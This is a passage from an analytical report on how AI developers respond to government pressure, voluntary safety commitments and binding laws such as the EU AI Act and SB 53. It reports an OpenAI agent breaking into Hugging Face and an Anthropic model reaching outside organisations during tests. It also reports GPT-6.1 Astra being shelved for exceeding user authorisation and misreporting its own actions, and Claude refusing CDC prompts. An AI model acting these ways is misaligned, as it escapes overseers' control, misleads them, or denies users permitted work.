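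The judges also disagreed about whether Anthropic could interfere with the military's use of Claude. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Both can be true, because a company that cannot alter a deployed model still trains the next one. By the summer the government was relying mainly on the argument that Anthropic might tamper with new models. Lin answered that the department tests every new model before using it, and that its records contained no explanation of why those tests would fail to detect tampering.

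The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the California case, the government repeatedly cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some prompts. Lin observed that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

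On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still pending in November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed decisions that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

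Anthropic could win its dispute with the Department of Defense and still lose the department as a customer. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department had almost finished replacing Claude in its classified work.

### What the model explains about the dispute

In the talks that began in the fall of 2025, Anthropic bargained, giving up most of its restrictions in the hope of keeping two, and it was still exchanging draft contracts with Michael in early March. Its public refusal on February 26 and its lawsuits were challenges. Amodei's offer to help the department find another supplier is harder to classify. It resembles what Oliver called escape, because the demand applied only to companies that wanted the contract, but Amodei made the offer openly. Hegseth's threat made escape costly because it extended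 the punishment to business unrelated to the contract.

Oliver's predictors conflict in this case. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense-related clients and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Dependence on that scale favors conformity, as does other suppliers' apparent acceptance of the clause. But the demand conflicted with the company's stated purpose and took away its control over how customers used its product, and both of these favor resistance. Legal coercion is difficult to score because no law required Anthropic to sign, and judges have since disagreed about whether the threatened punishment was legal.

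Pache and Santos's model gives a clearer answer if the dispute is separated into a conflict over means and a conflict over goals. Whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons is largely a question of means, since both sides wanted weapons that work, and better technology could resolve the disagreement. Whether a company should help with surveillance that the law permits, and whether it may set limits on the military at all, are questions about goals. The model would predict compromise on the first question and, if Anthropic's leaders were united, defiance on the other two. Anthropic compromised on most of its terms and refused on two, but it held to its limit on autonomous weapons as firmly as to its limit on surveillance. The model therefore explains the overall pattern better than it explains Anthropic's firmness on autonomous weapons.

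Some evidence of the leaders' views predates the refusal. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on these subjects, and he made the same case privately in emails to Michael. This makes the explanation less circular, but it doesn't show what others at the company thought. Some staff sold Claude to the government and had good reason to want a deal. If they argued for one, the correct row is "several sides, one stronger," which predicts the same response. Minutes of the February discussions might show whether anyone did so. They might also show that Amodei's own convictions decided the matter, or that he expected a refusal to impress customers and recruits.

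OpenAI is a useful comparison because it faced the same department in the same week. Its employees' brief shows that people at the company sympathized with Anthropic, but its leaders signed an agreement. In Pache and Santos's terms, both companies had internal advocates for limits, but only Anthropic's clearly included its leaders. This difference fits their model, though OpenAI's leaders may also have thought they had obtained the limits Anthropic wanted.

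#### Whose side Anthropic took

Anthropic's refusal of the department gave others what they wanted. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs for Anthropic from civil liberties groups, former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, investors and technology trade associations, and one for the department, from Thayer. Anthropic's supporters wrote after the refusal, so their briefs show who approved of it or feared the government's reaction, not who had pressed Anthropic to refuse. A trade association may just worry that its own members will be next. Not all of Anthropic's constituents were pleased. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with what it described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about the consequences of associating with it.

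The US government also included several constituents, which wanted different things from Anthropic at once. In April, while Lin's injunction was in force, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong hacking abilities. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. In the same months, the Defense Department was arguing in court that it could not trust the company. The record of Anthropic's response should therefore name the department and its leaders rather than "the US government."

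### Washington and Brussels

Developers also face different expectations in the United States and Europe. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but "we oppose any form of robust regulation." The European Union's AI Act applies to the same companies when they offer their models in Europe, and since August the European Commission has been able to fine them for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

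This conflict is milder than the one over Claude, because a developer can follow the AI Act without breaking American law, whereas a contract cannot both include and omit limits on surveillance. Trump objected to governments that regulate, not to companies that obey them. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, so it gave Anthropic no legal support for its two limits.

The conflict would worsen if the American government penalized companies for following European rules or for supporting similar rules at home. Amodei told his staff in February that the department disfavored Anthropic partly because it supported AI regulation. The D.C. Circuit majority rejected that explanation, but what happened to Anthropic may still make other developers more cautious about supporting regulation.

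The field fits Pache and Santos's description of where conflicting demands arise, because it has two strong authorities and nobody above them to settle disagreements. A developer could comply in Europe while asking Washington to press for weaker European rules, or escape by withholding a model from the European market. It could also apply the stricter rules everywhere. Much of the conflict is over means, such as which tests a developer must run and which documents it must hand over, so under Pache and Santos's model we would expect compromise more often than defiance.

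A company may also say different things in Brussels, where its lawyers deal with European regulators, and in Washington, where its lobbyists deal with an administration that dislikes regulation. If departments pass on the pressures they encounter, as Delmas and Toffel found, the company can praise careful oversight in one city and attack it in the other without anyone having planned it. It can also do so deliberately, and one way to tell is to check whether the same executives approved both statements.

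## How AI developers responded to voluntary commitments sought by governments

Governments have often asked AI developers for promises instead of passing laws. A developer faces no fine for refusing to make a promise, or for signing one and then doing nothing. The record of these promises therefore shows what companies do when legal coercion is weak.

### What the companies promised

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks with each other and governments, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images,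 publish the results of safety tests, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so the companies took on few duties for the models they were already selling.

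Britain made a narrower request at its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where four major developers agreed to let the government test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the government that access.

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea asked AI developers to commit to more. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first, including xAI. Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development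 of AI* (2024) also lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* adds companies from Asia and the Middle East, such as Samsung, G42 and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

Signing a voluntary commitment counts as acquiescence in words. It may also have been an attempt at influence, because a government that already has a company's promise has less reason to pass a law. A signature alone can't show whether the company had that aim.

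### Who published a safety framework

Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, before the request was made in Seoul, so they were not responding to it. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, probably with the summit in mind. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris deadline. By the deadline, xAI had published only a draft, which covered future models but not the ones it was selling. xAI promised a final version within three months but took six.

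Mistral and Z.ai still had no published safety framework in June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The table shows only the grades for safety frameworks.

| Developer | First safety framework | Response to the request to publish | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Already had one | B− |
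| OpenAI | December 2023 | Already had one | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Complied early | C |
| Meta | February 2025 | Complied on time | C− |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | Complied late | D |
| Z.ai | None | Dismissed | D− |
| Mistral | None | Dismissed | F |

"Dismissed" is the least bad label for Mistral and Z.ai. Signing and then doing nothing is misleading, which suggests avoidance, but neither company is concealing much, since anyone who looks can see that they have published no frameworks. Mistral told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That objection concerns the grades and doesn't explain why Mistral promised a framework and never published one.

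DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the voluntary commitments in Seoul, so they did not break a promise. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies make few voluntary commitments partly because they deal with their government through binding rules and official standards.

A company can publish its framework by the deadline and still leave out what it promised to include. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded each signer's framework and concluded that companies had fallen short. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group did credit OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and deceptive models.

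### Scoring conduct against promises

The most systematic check on whether companies kept their White House commitments is Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

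OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. The average was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right, because none of the other five companies scored above two-thirds.)

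The average score of 53.3% is based on public evidence, so it does not show that companies kept about half their promises. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, and companies had promised to publish such evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. Other scores are generous. Most companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they don't make models that produce any. Wang and colleagues also gave Meta credit for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

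The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing is some evidence that a company was already taking these precautions, but little evidence about whether signing caused it to take more. Testing for that effect would require scores from before July 2023, which nobody has published.

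The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' safety more broadly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026, and a survey that five of the companies completed. The experts graded against their own idea of adequate safety, with no fixed weights, so the grades do not show how many promises a company kept. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. The institute says it cannot verify what companies report about themselves.

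The two assessments rank OpenAI and Anthropic in opposite order, but both find that a few large developers do much more than the rest and that none does everything it was asked to do.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Examining a single release can reveal more about how a developer treats a promise than a score does. On March 25, 2025, Google released its most capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the public without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental, had tested the model internally, and would publish a card when it made the model generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April and details of its tests for dangerous capabilities near the end of the month.

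In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI UK, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Among other things, they asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, check the safety of its models, including Gemini 2.5.

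Google could defend itself on the wording of the Seoul commitments, which require companies to be open about how they carry them out but set no date for publishing test results. Its conduct is harder to defend under the White House commitments, which call for a report on every significant new public release. A model that anyone can try is public, even if its developer labels it otherwise.

From late March to late April, Google's response seems best classified as avoidance. Calling the release experimental resembles what Oliver called escape, since it moved the model outside the category that Google thought the duty covered. The later documents were late compliance. In its August reply, Google accepted the demand and disputed only whether it had failed to meet it, so the reply was not defiance.

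OpenAI took a similar approach that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies defined the scope of the promise themselves and then conformed to that version.

### Companies that write their own rules

In *Setting Your Own Standards*, Okhmatovskiy and David (2012) studied an earlier case in which companies responded to a government's voluntary standard with standards of their own. In 2002 Russia's securities regulator issued an 86-page code of corporate governance that every company found hard to meet in full. Of 265 large companies, 75 had adopted their own governance codes by January 2007, and only four of these codes predated the official one.

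The companies' own codes varied widely. The official code required at least a quarter of a board's members to be independent. The telephone company YuTK required three of its eleven directors to be independent, while the carmaker AvtoVaz merely called independent directors important. Okhmatovskiy and David call vague codes like AvtoVaz's ceremonial. They call the adoption of an alternative standard "substitution" and regard it as distinct from Oliver's five responses. Substitution goes beyond partial conformity because the company offers investors another benchmark by which to judge it.

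Different factors explained whether companies adopted a code and how strict it was. Companies whose shares traded on a Russian exchange were about four times as likely to adopt a code at any given time. Each board member shared with a company that already had a code raised the chance by 23%. Companies also copied others in their industry, but not in their region. These factors were meant to explain only adoption. To explain strictness, Okhmatovskiy and David looked at how much companies depended on small shareholders, whom strict codes protect. More profitable companies, which need new investors less, wrote vaguer codes. The evidence on companies with one dominant owner was weaker. Okhmatovskiy and David did not check whether companies followed their codes.

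The comparison with AI developers is inexact because the Russian companies replaced an official standard, whereas the governments in Seoul asked developers to write their own thresholds. According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the European Union also planned to develop shared thresholds before the Paris summit, but the summit produced none. Writing a framework was therefore compliance rather than substitution. Substitution better describes what some developers did next, when they replaced their own strict standards with looser ones.

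### How developers loosened their frameworks

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the pledge). It dropped that commitment in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The new policy recommends measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic also promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts and to publish regular risk reports, some with outside review. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes a TIME report, says Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

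Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development was competition. If a careful developer paused while others continued, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member wanted more flexible responses than a single trigger for stopping, and that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

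Every developer can make this argument, and if each continues because the others would, no one stops, even if all of them would prefer to. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Anthropic also had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and a pledge to pause is only useful if the developer keeps it when pausing would be a disadvantage. The best counterargument is that Anthropic might lose its position by pausing without making anyone safer. That depends on whether other developers or governments would have followed its example, which nobody knows.

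In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments but gave it credit for saying so. He argued that it is more honest to break a commitment officially than to break it silently later or change the policy just before a release.

The other frameworks changed too. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has weakened its own. The reviewers found little in xAI's framework that could be weakened, because it had no procedure linking a crossed threshold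 to a decision about release.

Anthropic's change was a compromise on the Seoul commitments as a whole, because the company still publishes a framework and assesses its models. But its response to the specific promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot control looks more like a challenge. The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do, and Anthropic openly argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe. Anthropic was free to change its own pledge to pause, which was older than the Seoul commitments, but not the promise it made in Seoul.

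OpenAI's change is a milder compromise because it only allowed for a future exception. Google's and Meta's changes were also compromises if the companies announced them plainly, but were closer to avoidance if readers had to compare two versions to notice them. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, provided developers in several countries stopped together on terms outsiders could verify. This resembles bargaining, except that neither company said what would trigger the pause or who would decide.

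### GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers that loosen their promises may still hold back a model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, as a model that could do more complex work with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within what users had authorized and whether it reported its own actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

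OpenAI complied with its own standard at some sacrifice, though probably a moderate one, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. A harder test of compliance would be a model that customers wanted and that only its developer knew was dangerous.

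The evidence also does not support crediting the Seoul summit with the decision. Accounts of the decision mention the company's standards, not a promise to a government, and none says that the model crossed a threshold in OpenAI's framework. By September the European Commission could also fine developers, so the setting was no longer purely voluntary. Still, a company's written commitments are an imperfect guide to its conduct, because it may do less than it committed to or more. Nine months after Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, it delayed training its next model.

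### Why companies sign and why they follow through

Oliver's voluntary diffusion predictor seems to fit the signatures well. Signing is public and takes little effort, and a company that stays out while its competitors sign may look careless. Eight more companies signed within two months of the first seven in Washington, and more organizations had joined the Seoul list by February 2025. But the first seven signed together because the White House had negotiated with all of them, so they can't have been copying a practice that was already common. The prospect of regulation may have mattered as much, since the companies agreed to keep their White House commitments only until laws covered the same issues.

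Imitation explains conduct less well. Apple signed after 15 other companies, when the practice had spread furthest, and got the lowest score. This is only weakly suggestive, because Apple had less than six months to publish evidence before Wang and colleagues stopped collecting it. But the September 2023 signers had over 15 months and still scored well below the July group.

The scores fit the prediction about interconnectedness better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for sharing safety practices, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other developers. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help its members keep such commitments. But its members are also among the largest developers and the ones governments watch most closely, so the scores can't separate the effect of their ties from that of their size or visibility.

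A more promising explanation, from the Russian study, is that pressure from peers leads organizations to adopt a document and dependence determines its contents. For AI developers, this would mean that the strictest frameworks belong to companies whose customers, staff or investors care most about safety and could leave, though nobody has measured this.

Diffusion may also work against safety, because exceptions can spread the same way safeguards do. OpenAI wrote its exception for competitors' behavior ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found similar conditions in other frameworks. This order does not prove that anyone copied OpenAI. Anthropic said it was worried about how fast its competitors were building models, not about what they had written in their policies.

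## How AI developers responded to binding safety laws

Oliver predicts that legal coercion leads organizations to acquiesce, and safety laws test this more directly than voluntary promises do. Frontier developers now have to obey safety laws in the European Union and California, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. These laws are so new that there is better evidence about what companies have signed and published than about how they treat their models.

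### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it is based. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), such a company must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. If the model may pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, the company must also test the model, reduce risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047.

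These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

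Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced SB 1047, also introduced California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. The law relies mainly on transparency. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change to it within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and not punish staff who warn of catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, imposes similar duties after amendments brought it closer to California's law.

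| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Size of company | Any | Full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Central duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
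| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforceable from | August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The European fine is the largest. It is capped at 3% of turnover, or at €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission could therefore fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, while a violation in California would cost the same developer at most $1 million. The AI Act should score well above SB 53 on legal coercion, one of Oliver's predictors. But under SB 53, a large developer can now break the law by departing from its own published safety framework.

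### Who signed the European code

The AI Act sets out what developers must achieve but not exactly how. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, that fills in the details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the Commission promised signers less paperwork and more predictability, because it would focus its enforcement on whether they kept to the code.

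The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page lists 21 companies that signed in full, including Amazon, IBM and Mistral. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list. The table below gives six developers' stated reasons for their decisions. OpenAI's comes from The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, and Microsoft's from a Reuters interview quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. The objections from xAI and Meta come from The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* and Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), respectively.

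| Developer | Decision | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | The code advances transparency, safety and accountability |
| Google | Signed in full | It hoped Europeans would get access to good AI tools, but warned that the rules could slow development and expose trade secrets |
| Microsoft | Signed in full | It wanted to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry |
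| OpenAI | Signed in full | The code is a workable way to meet EU rules and would help it grow in Europe |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only | It supports AI safety, but thought the other parts would harm innovation and the copyright rules went too far |
| Meta | Refused | The code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the AI Act |

Signing in full counts as acquiescence, at least in words. Google acquiesced under protest. Mistral acquiesced after trying to influence the EU by joining other European companies in asking it to delay the Act by two years. xAI compromised openly, since it said which chapter it accepted.

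### What Meta's refusal shows

Meta challenged the code but did not refuse to obey the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The same applies to xAI for the two chapters it did not sign.

The refusal shows that Meta preferred making its own case to the AI Office to accepting the code's methods. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, had a point about the code's scope. For example, the safety chapter calls for developers of the riskiest models to bring in independent evaluators in many cases, which the Act does not expressly require. The Commission could answer that the Act's duty to evaluate models is so general that any useful guide to it must include measures the Act doesn't mention.

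Meta had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, which carried no penalties, but it refused to sign the document that a regulator would use to judge it. The refusal fits Oliver's predictions about cost and loss of discretion, because legal backing gives a signature consequences, though it seems to contradict her prediction about coercion. It also suggests that some companies signed the earlier commitments readily because they required so little. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier documents contained no copyright rules.

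Refusing to sign the code may make less difference in practice than it did on paper. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office assumes in its questions that a company has either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in dealings with the EU, so he has seen the process from their side. If he is right, the code is becoming the standard for all providers, including Meta.

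### What developers have published and filed

Developers have announced several changes they attribute to the AI Act. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic would put an unnoticeable watermark in text from future Claude models and that users would get a tool to detect it. OpenAI was publishing summaries of its training data and embedding signals that show where content came from. Google and Meta had said they would adopt and develop tools to mark AI-generated content, and Microsoft described changes to its internal governance and risk management.

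Meta also said it would work with the AI Office to keep its approach to compliance "practical, interoperable and genuinely useful." A company can therefore reject the code and still cooperate with the regulator. However, most of these measures concern transparency, such as watermarking, which does not stop a model from helping someone build a weapon.

Outsiders cannot easily see what developers do about the most serious risks. Signers of the safety chapter send the AI Office their frameworks and reports on each model, but must publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral still had no published framework in June 2026. It may have given one to the AI Office since then, or its models may not have required one.

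The filings in California are also mostly confidential. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. Outsiders can, however, read the developers' frameworks. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* covering cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company kept its older *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a separate, voluntary document.

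A company that keeps its voluntary safety policy separate from the document the law requires can choose which of its promises the state can enforce. Anthropic said it kept them separate because a voluntary policy can aim higher than the law requires. But two months later it dropped its pledge to pause, which was in the voluntary policy. There is no evidence that SB 53 caused the change, which Anthropic attributed to competition. Still, a law that punishes companies for breaking their own policies gives them a reason to promise less or to put their promises in documents the law doesn't cover.

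#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul frameworks, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had just released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behavior at that risk level and that the company had released the model without them.

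OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could. OpenAI had given this reasoning in the model's safety report, so it did not conceal its interpretation.

The dispute depends on the wording of a policy that OpenAI wrote and can change. OpenAI openly explained why it thought it had complied with the law, but if the Midas Project's reading of the policy is correct, OpenAI broke it. Only California's attorney general can sue over such a violation, so the complaint has no legal effect unless the attorney general acts on it.

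### The Commission's first four months of enforcement

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on August 24. Providers whose models pose a systemic risk also got questions about their duty to reduce it. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies.

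By then the Commission had two incidents to examine. During tests that summer, an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organizations. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. On October 9 it also called a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss loss of control over models. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices.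 It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could open the investigations in December or delay them until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. By December 6, then, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or fined either company.

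A fine would take some time even if the Commission opened proceedings at once. Under the procedure in force since August 10, a company can see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). The AI Office is also small. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Its staff have to assess claims by companies that know far more about their own models.

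Both companies complied with the requests at least by answering them. Their earlier, insufficient documents are harder to classify. A company may have misjudged what the office wanted, or it may have compromised by handing over part of it and hoping that would be enough. It may also have kept its most sensitive work away from inspection, which Oliver called buffering. If the documents omitted something the company already knew and the office had clearly asked for, that would help to decide between these explanations.

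### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The Commission's case may depend on whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. The Act does not cover research, testing or development on a model before a company puts it on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over them. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

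Both views have some merit. The exemption exists so that regulators don't supervise every experiment, and on a plain reading a security test of an unreleased model is an experiment. But developers have to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, and a company that cannot contain a model in its own test environment has probably underestimated what the model can do. Much may depend on whether these or closely related models were already on sale in Europe when they escaped.

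The exemption has an exception for "testing in real world conditions," but it probably doesn't apply here, even though the agents reached real organizations. The Act uses the phrase for trials in which a company deliberately tests a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and neither company meant its agents to leave it.

If the lawyers are right, the Act does not apply at the stage when a developer knows least about a new model. Developers may become more reluctant to publish accounts of accidents if the Commission is right, although the duty to report serious incidents limits what they can withhold. OpenAI's notification fits poorly with the argument that the Act does not apply, but a cautious legal department might notify a regulator without conceding that it does.

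In Oliver's terms, relying on the exemption in court would be "challenge", and moving dangerous work to an earlier stage of development to keep it outside the Act would be "escape". The evidence so far shows neither.

### Obeying the letter of the law

A company can follow the wording of a law and still defeat its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this "avoision," a blend of lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and lists ways companies might do it under the AI Act. The list includes only conduct that obeys the Act's wording, runs against its intent and saves the company something.

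They sort the methods by how much of the Act a company escapes. A company might argue that its product falls outside the Act's scope, claim an exemption, or accept that the Act applies and fit the product into a category with lighter duties. The Act was too new to have produced much evidence when they wrote, so they relied mainly on what companies and governments had done under other laws.

| Method | Part of the Act | Observed or hypothetical |
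|---|---|---|
| Put a person between the model and the customer, so that the system seems less autonomous | Scope | Hypothetical |
| Run computations on servers outside the EU | Scope | Hypothetical here. Google used a similar argument against an Illinois privacy law, but the judge refused to dismiss the case |
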